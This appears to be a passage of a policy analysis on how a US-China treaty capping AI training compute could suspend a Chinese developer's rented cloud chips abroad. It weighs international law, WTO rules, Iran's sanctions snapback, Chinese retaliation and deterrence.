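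Article 52 of the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) requires an injured state to demand compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate before taking countermeasures. But the state may take urgent countermeasures to preserve its rights before giving notice. The commission's commentary gives the example of a state that would empty its foreign bank accounts as soon as it received notice. A developer that can copy its checkpoints home within hours poses much the same problem, so Washington would have a good argument for freezing the account before giving notice.

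Countermeasures should also be reversible as far as possible. If a state has several effective measures to choose from, the commission expects it to pick one that lets it resume its obligations later. That favours suspending an account and preserving the checkpoints over deleting data or damaging chips.

### Proportion and premature action

Under article 51 a countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury, though the two need not match exactly. A 1978 arbitration arose after France refused to let an American airline switch to a different size of aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast. Washington's countermeasure was to suspend all Air France flights to Los Angeles, and the arbitrators accepted it. The International Court of Justice was stricter in 1997, when it ruled that Czechoslovakia had acted disproportionately by diverting the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint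 dam project.

Closing only the tenancy that is breaking a cap would probably pass this test, but closing all of them might not, because that would remove about 12 times as much compute as the forbidden run was using. The 36,000 B200s in the 71-day example equal about 82,000 H100s by TPP, whereas Chinese companies rent the equivalent of roughly a million H100s.

China's breach would not excuse a cut-off that broke an American promise to Malaysia. But the commission accepts that a countermeasure may cause companies to lose business or even go bankrupt, so a Malaysian operator that only lost rental income would have no grounds for complaint under these rules.

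Instead of taking a countermeasure, Washington could invoke article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which lets a party to a bilateral treaty suspend or terminate it after a material breach by the other. Secretly exceeding the cap would almost certainly be a material breach, but filing a report two weeks late probably would not. The United States has never ratified the convention but treats much of it as customary law.

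Suspending the whole treaty is a poor way to stop a training run, because it would also release China from the cap. Article 60 also allows partial suspension, so Washington could withhold the rental quota and try to keep the limits in force, though Beijing is unlikely to keep observing them for long.

The Danube case shows the risk of acting before a breach occurs. Hungary announced in May 1992 that it was terminating the dam treaty, while Czechoslovakia was still building the works for the diversion. The court held that Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the water that October, so Hungary's termination was premature. On day 20 of the hypothetical run, the developer likewise has not yet passed a cap of 10^26 operations. The drafters could avoid this problem by requiring developers to declare large runs before starting them, so that an undeclared run would be a breach from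 its first day.

### The security exception in the WTO's services agreement

Beijing might also complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The General Agreement on Trade in Services covers computer services, but its obligations mainly protect foreign suppliers from discrimination. A Chinese developer that rents from Microsoft is a customer, so an order to stop serving it may not breach the agreement. Chip licences concern goods and come under a separate agreement, whose security exception is very similar to the one for services.

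If the services agreement did apply, Washington would rely on article XIV *bis*, which allows a member to take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. The United States has long argued that each member alone can judge whether the exception applies. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine over goods in transit, and ruled that panels could check whether an emergency existed. In 2022 another panel found that no such emergency justified American tariffs on steel and aluminium.

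A credible report that a rival was secretly training a dangerous model looks more like an emergency than cheap steel imports do. In any case, a WTO ruling would come too late to matter. A panel usually takes more than a year, and the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since 2019, so a state that loses can file an appeal that nobody will hear. The same weakness helps Beijing. WTO members are supposed to get authorisation before retaliating with trade measures, but neither government is likely to wait for it.

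### Iran's snapback as a model

Under the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, Iran limited its nuclear programme and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran. Russia or China could have vetoed any later attempt to restore the sanctions, so the negotiators made their return the default. If a participant in the deal notified the Council of significant non-performance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

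On 28 August 2025, France, Germany and Britain began the 30-day process for restoring UN sanctions on Iran. They offered a delay if Iran resumed talks, let inspectors in and accounted for its highly enriched uranium. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the Security Council's 15 votes. On 26 September, a Russian and Chinese proposal to postpone the deadline by six months also won four votes, and the sanctions returned the next night.

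A compute treaty could adopt the reversed default. If one party made a formal accusation supported by a minimum of evidence, the tenant's quota would lapse after 48 hours unless a joint panel voted to keep it. The accused could no longer keep its access by stalling. But the accuser would gain a good deal of power, so the treaty would need a penalty for false accusations.

Much else in the Iranian model would not work for compute. A 30-day wait is far too long for a 71-day run. The deal also exempted existing contracts from renewed sanctions if they complied with its terms. A similar exemption in a compute treaty could leave operators arguing for months over whether a five-year lease had to end.

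The sanctions had legal force because the Security Council can bind every UN member. China and the United States are both permanent members, and neither would let the Council impose such penalties on it. They would have to create their own mechanism, which would not bind Malaysia or Japan unless those countries also signed an agreement.

Iran's experience also suggests that penalties can reduce compliance. Russia, China and Iran all rejected the snapback as invalid, so governments now disagree about whether the sanctions are in force. The deal had recorded Iran's position that restored sanctions would be grounds to stop performing its commitments. After the snapback, Iran abandoned an inspection agreement that it had signed with the UN's atomic agency in September. If Washington closed an account in Johor, Beijing could similarly respond by expelling inspectors from data centres in China.

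### What draft AI agreements propose

Researchers, not governments, wrote the published treaty drafts, which cover counting chips more thoroughly than ending a customer's cloud rental. One of the most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Under this draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility.

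This approach covers renting almost incidentally, because inspectors would monitor the chips in Indonesia regardless of who was using them. A tenancy the size of INF Tech's would reach the limit in about six days. The draft's enforcement provisions go as far as military force against a state that persists with forbidden development, but a government that wants to stop one suspicious tenant needs a much more limited measure.

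Scholefield, Martin and Barten come closer to that in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). They propose audits of models above a compute threshold, overseen by a network of national AI safety institutes with authority to pause development. For rented compute, it would be better to give that authority to the institute of the country that hosts the chips, because the developer's home government may be the one accused of cheating.

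The operating licences proposed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would be the neatest solution, but nobody yet makes chips that require them.

### A graduated sequence

A treaty could require the accuser to escalate in steps. It would first ask the host government who the tenant is and how many chip-hours it has used. Inspectors would then compare the operator's logs with the building's electricity use and the traffic between the chips. If the answers were unsatisfactory, the tenant would lose half its quota, and then its account.

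The obvious objection is delay. This table applies a fast and a slow timetable to the 71-day run, with the first query on day 20 and the developer working at half speed once it has lost half its chips:

| Step | Fast timetable | Run completed by the end of the step | Slow timetable | Run completed by the end of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 2 days | 31% | 14 days | 48% |
| Inspection | 5 days | 38% | 30 days | 90% |
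| Half quota | 7 days | 43% | 30 days | All of it, on day 79 |
| Suspension | Begins on day 34 | 43% | Too late | – |

The slow sequence, with two weeks for a reply and a month for an inspection, would be quick by diplomatic standards, but it fails completely. Even the fast sequence lets the developer do another ten and a half days' worth of work at full speed. That work would save the developer nearly two months if it later had to continue on the smaller Chinese cluster.

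The query also alerts the developer, so a temporary hold before the inspection could replace a suspension after it. The operator would pause the job, block outside traffic and preserve the checkpoints for five days. At $7 an hour per chip, leaving 36,000 chips idle for that long would cost about $30 million, which the accuser could agree to pay if inspectors found nothing wrong.

A lighter hold would block outside traffic but let the run continue. This would stop a guilty developer from retrieving the model it was training, while an innocent one would lose very little, provided that its job needed nothing from outside. Inspectors would have to check what people carry out of the building as well as monitor the network, because an engineer could leave with hard drives. If the inspection ran late, the run would have to be stopped completely.

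The treaty should cover restoring access in as much detail as cutting it off. It could make a suspension lapse after 14 days unless inspectors had found a breach or the panel had renewed it. Once it lapsed, the operator would have to reopen the account, return the checkpoints and give the tenant as many chips as before. So that this remains possible, the parties should forbid termination during the dispute. Washington would also have to confirm in writing that the operator could lawfully resume service, or the operator's lawyers and lenders might hesitate for weeks.

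A developer that really had broken the cap could earn back access in stages, starting with a small, closely monitored quota. Without some chance of regaining access, it would have little reason to hand over the forbidden checkpoint.

### Beijing's warning and the truce

Beijing's response to the November rule gives an idea of how it might answer a cut-off. On 17 November 2026, the day after Washington announced the rule, China's commerce ministry said it would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). But the commerce ministry also urged talks, and a trade truce was due to end in January (Stanciuc,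 *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*, 2026).

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of minerals. It restricted exports of certain rare earths in April 2025, and a magnet shortage forced Ford to close its Chicago plant for a week that May. In October, Beijing extended the controls to foreign products with even trace Chinese content (Baskaran, 2025, *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*). American law similarly continues to apply to chips after they leave the country. Beijing also planned to review exports for making advanced chips case by case.

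The October controls came ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to listed companies' subsidiaries. The leaders then met in South Korea, and each side suspended its measures for a year. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 Beijing extended its pause to 10 January 2027. Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) reports that Washington extended its own suspension of the subsidiaries rule.

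A week after threatening countermeasures, Beijing made another concession. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that China extended until 27 January a pause in its near-total ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. A researcher at a commerce ministry think tank called the extension a sign of goodwill in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A separate ban on supplying American military users stayed in force.

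Beijing could also be using the short extensions to maintain its threat. Both pauses end before the November rule's licence deadline of 17 February, so Beijing can see how BIS treats the early applications before deciding whether to renew the pauses.

It has also retaliated on a smaller scale. On 8 June 2026 Washington added companies to its list of Chinese military companies. On 22 June Beijing restricted exports to ten American firms, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* judged the effect on China's magnet exports largely symbolic. Beijing also barred 46 American firms from government procurement, according to Seth (2026), in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?*

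In both exchanges Beijing responded within about two weeks and chose a measure it could withdraw. A mineral ban would be meant to make the cut-off too expensive for Washington to maintain, though it would not restart a training run, and factories with stockpiles could keep going for weeks. If Washington had accused the wrong developer, the ban might even be a lawful countermeasure, because an injured state may suspend a different kind of obligation from the one breached. Beijing would not have this justification if the accusation was right.

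Negotiators could make the treaty less one-sided by having Beijing guarantee a supply of rare earths in return for a rental quota. Beijing cannot cut off American developers' compute, but it could then suspend the rare earth supply, as Washington could suspend the quota, under the same rules on notice and restoration.

### Chinese law and the operators caught between two governments

Beijing can also punish the company that closes the account. Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids companies from carrying out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organisations. Morrison Foerster's *China's Court Takes Expansive View in Applying the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2026) describes a recent case that shows how broadly Chinese courts will apply the law.

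In 2022 a Hong Kong subsidiary of Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, hired a Singaporean carrier to ship equipment to Panama. Hikvision itself was on the US Entity List. When the cargo arrived, the carrier asked who would use it, and the subsidiary disclosed only that some of it was going to Venezuela and Nicaragua. The carrier sent everything back to Shanghai in June 2023, relying on a clause that let it return risky cargo. The subsidiary sued, and the Shanghai Maritime Court awarded it the full value of the shipment plus interest. The contract was under Singaporean law and neither party came from mainland China, but the court held that the sanctions law took priority.

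A data-centre operator in Singapore could easily end up in the carrier's position. Even if its contract let it stop service to obey US export rules, a Chinese court could disregard that clause. The tenant might not be able to collect on the judgment, though. The carrier had an affiliate in Shanghai, but a neocloud with no property in China would have less to lose unless a foreign court agreed to enforce the judgment. The subsidiary sued in October 2023 and China's Supreme People's Court published the decision only in June 2026, which is too slow to help a developer in the middle of a training run.

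Beijing strengthened these powers in April 2026 with two decrees. Under Decree 834, foreign companies that disrupt supplies to Chinese firms may face trade restrictions, investment bans and visa suspensions, according to Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026). Decree 835 deals with foreign laws that Beijing considers improperly extraterritorial. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* explains that officials can order a company not to carry out such a law, and can add foreigners who help enforce it to a "malicious entity list". They may then freeze the Chinese assets of a company on the list, fine it or stop it trading with China. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) says the decrees mostly organise and extend powers that Beijing has built up since 2020.

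These threats would affect some operators more than others. Microsoft and Amazon have staff in China and offer cloud services there through local partners. A Chinese company owns a quarter of DayOne, which gets most of its revenue from ByteDance. Nscale might worry far more about losing its Nvidia supply than about anything a Chinese court could do.

So far host governments have tended to side with Washington. Malaysia's trade minister told data centres to comply with the November rule (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Malaysia has also advised operators not to host or serve seven companies on the US blacklist, including Megaspeed (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026). The country has much to lose whichever side it takes. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the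 first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, 2026), and Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market (Garcia Herrero, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, 2026).

A treaty could protect operators from this conflict if China agreed that a suspension under the treaty's procedure does not count as improper foreign jurisdiction, and promised not to list or sue an operator that carries it out. Existing practice provides some basis for this. When the commerce ministry issued its first blocking order in May 2026, against US sanctions on five Chinese refineries, it said that the order did not affect China's international obligations.

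### Trust in American clouds

Customers with no connection to China would notice the cut-off too. In October 2025 the International Criminal Court, whose prosecutor had lost his Microsoft email account, said it would replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

American providers have tried to reassure their European customers. Microsoft promised in April 2025 to fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in January 2026, with its own management and staff in the EU. A lawsuit might delay or narrow an order, but an American company cannot promise to disobey American law. In June 2025, Microsoft's legal director in France told French senators that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the US government without French approval.

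Customers complain about their cloud providers more often than they leave them. Synergy estimated in 2025 that European providers had about 15% of their home market, a share that had hardly changed in three years. Moving a large organisation to a new cloud is slow and expensive, and the European alternatives offer fewer services.

However, even a small loss of trust could cost American firms more than the tenancy brings in. They earn roughly $133 billion a quarter from cloud services, so losing 1% of that would cost them about $5 billion a year. Renting out the hypothetical cluster of 36,000 chips at $7 per chip per hour would bring in about $2.2 billion a year.

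Customers' reactions would depend on how Washington cut off access. A hospital in Munich has little reason to fear a procedure that covers only very large training runs, names the tenant and ends after 14 days if there is no finding. It has more reason to worry if Washington closes accounts by telephone and refuses to explain. A treaty procedure would therefore help American providers as well as Chinese tenants.

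### Whether the threat deters a breach or hastens one

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat works only with a matching assurance. The target must believe that it will be punished if it disobeys and spared if it obeys. A Chinese developer that expects to lose access to its rented chips whatever it does has no reason to respect the cap.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *V* be the value to the developer of keeping its rented chips, and *G* its gain from a forbidden run. Let *q* be the chance that Washington catches the run in time, and *r* the chance that Washington ends the tenancy for some other reason. If being caught costs the developer both the model and the chips, it does better by complying when:

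*q × (1 − r) × V > (1 − q) × G*

If the developer has a 50% chance of being caught and doesn't fear an arbitrary cut-off, it complies as long as the forbidden model is worth less to it than continued access to the rented chips. If it also sees a 50% chance of losing the chips anyway, it complies only if the model is worth less than half as much as that access. Frequent cut-offs for unrelated reasons therefore weaken the threat, as does anything that makes the rented chips less valuable, such as better Chinese chips.

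The developer's incentives also change during the run. Before it begins training, the threat of losing access may well deter it. On day 60, it needs only 11 more days to finish the model and take it home, so a warning then would give it a strong reason to hurry.

There is good evidence that Chinese companies stock up when they expect restrictions, as they did with foreign memory chips in 2024 and rented Nvidia capacity in November 2026. None of this stockpiling broke an agreement, so it doesn't show that threats encourage cheating. Under a treaty, though, a company might respond to a threat by starting a large run early, before Washington could close its account.

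A threat is least likely to have this effect if it is narrow and the developer can predict when Washington will carry it out. Beijing would have to believe that a developer within its quota was safe even during a quarrel over tariffs or Taiwan. Washington will have difficulty convincing it, since it imposed the November rule during a truce and three days before a summit. Washington could make the promise more believable by letting a joint panel, instead of the Commerce Department alone, decide whether a suspension continues after the first few days.
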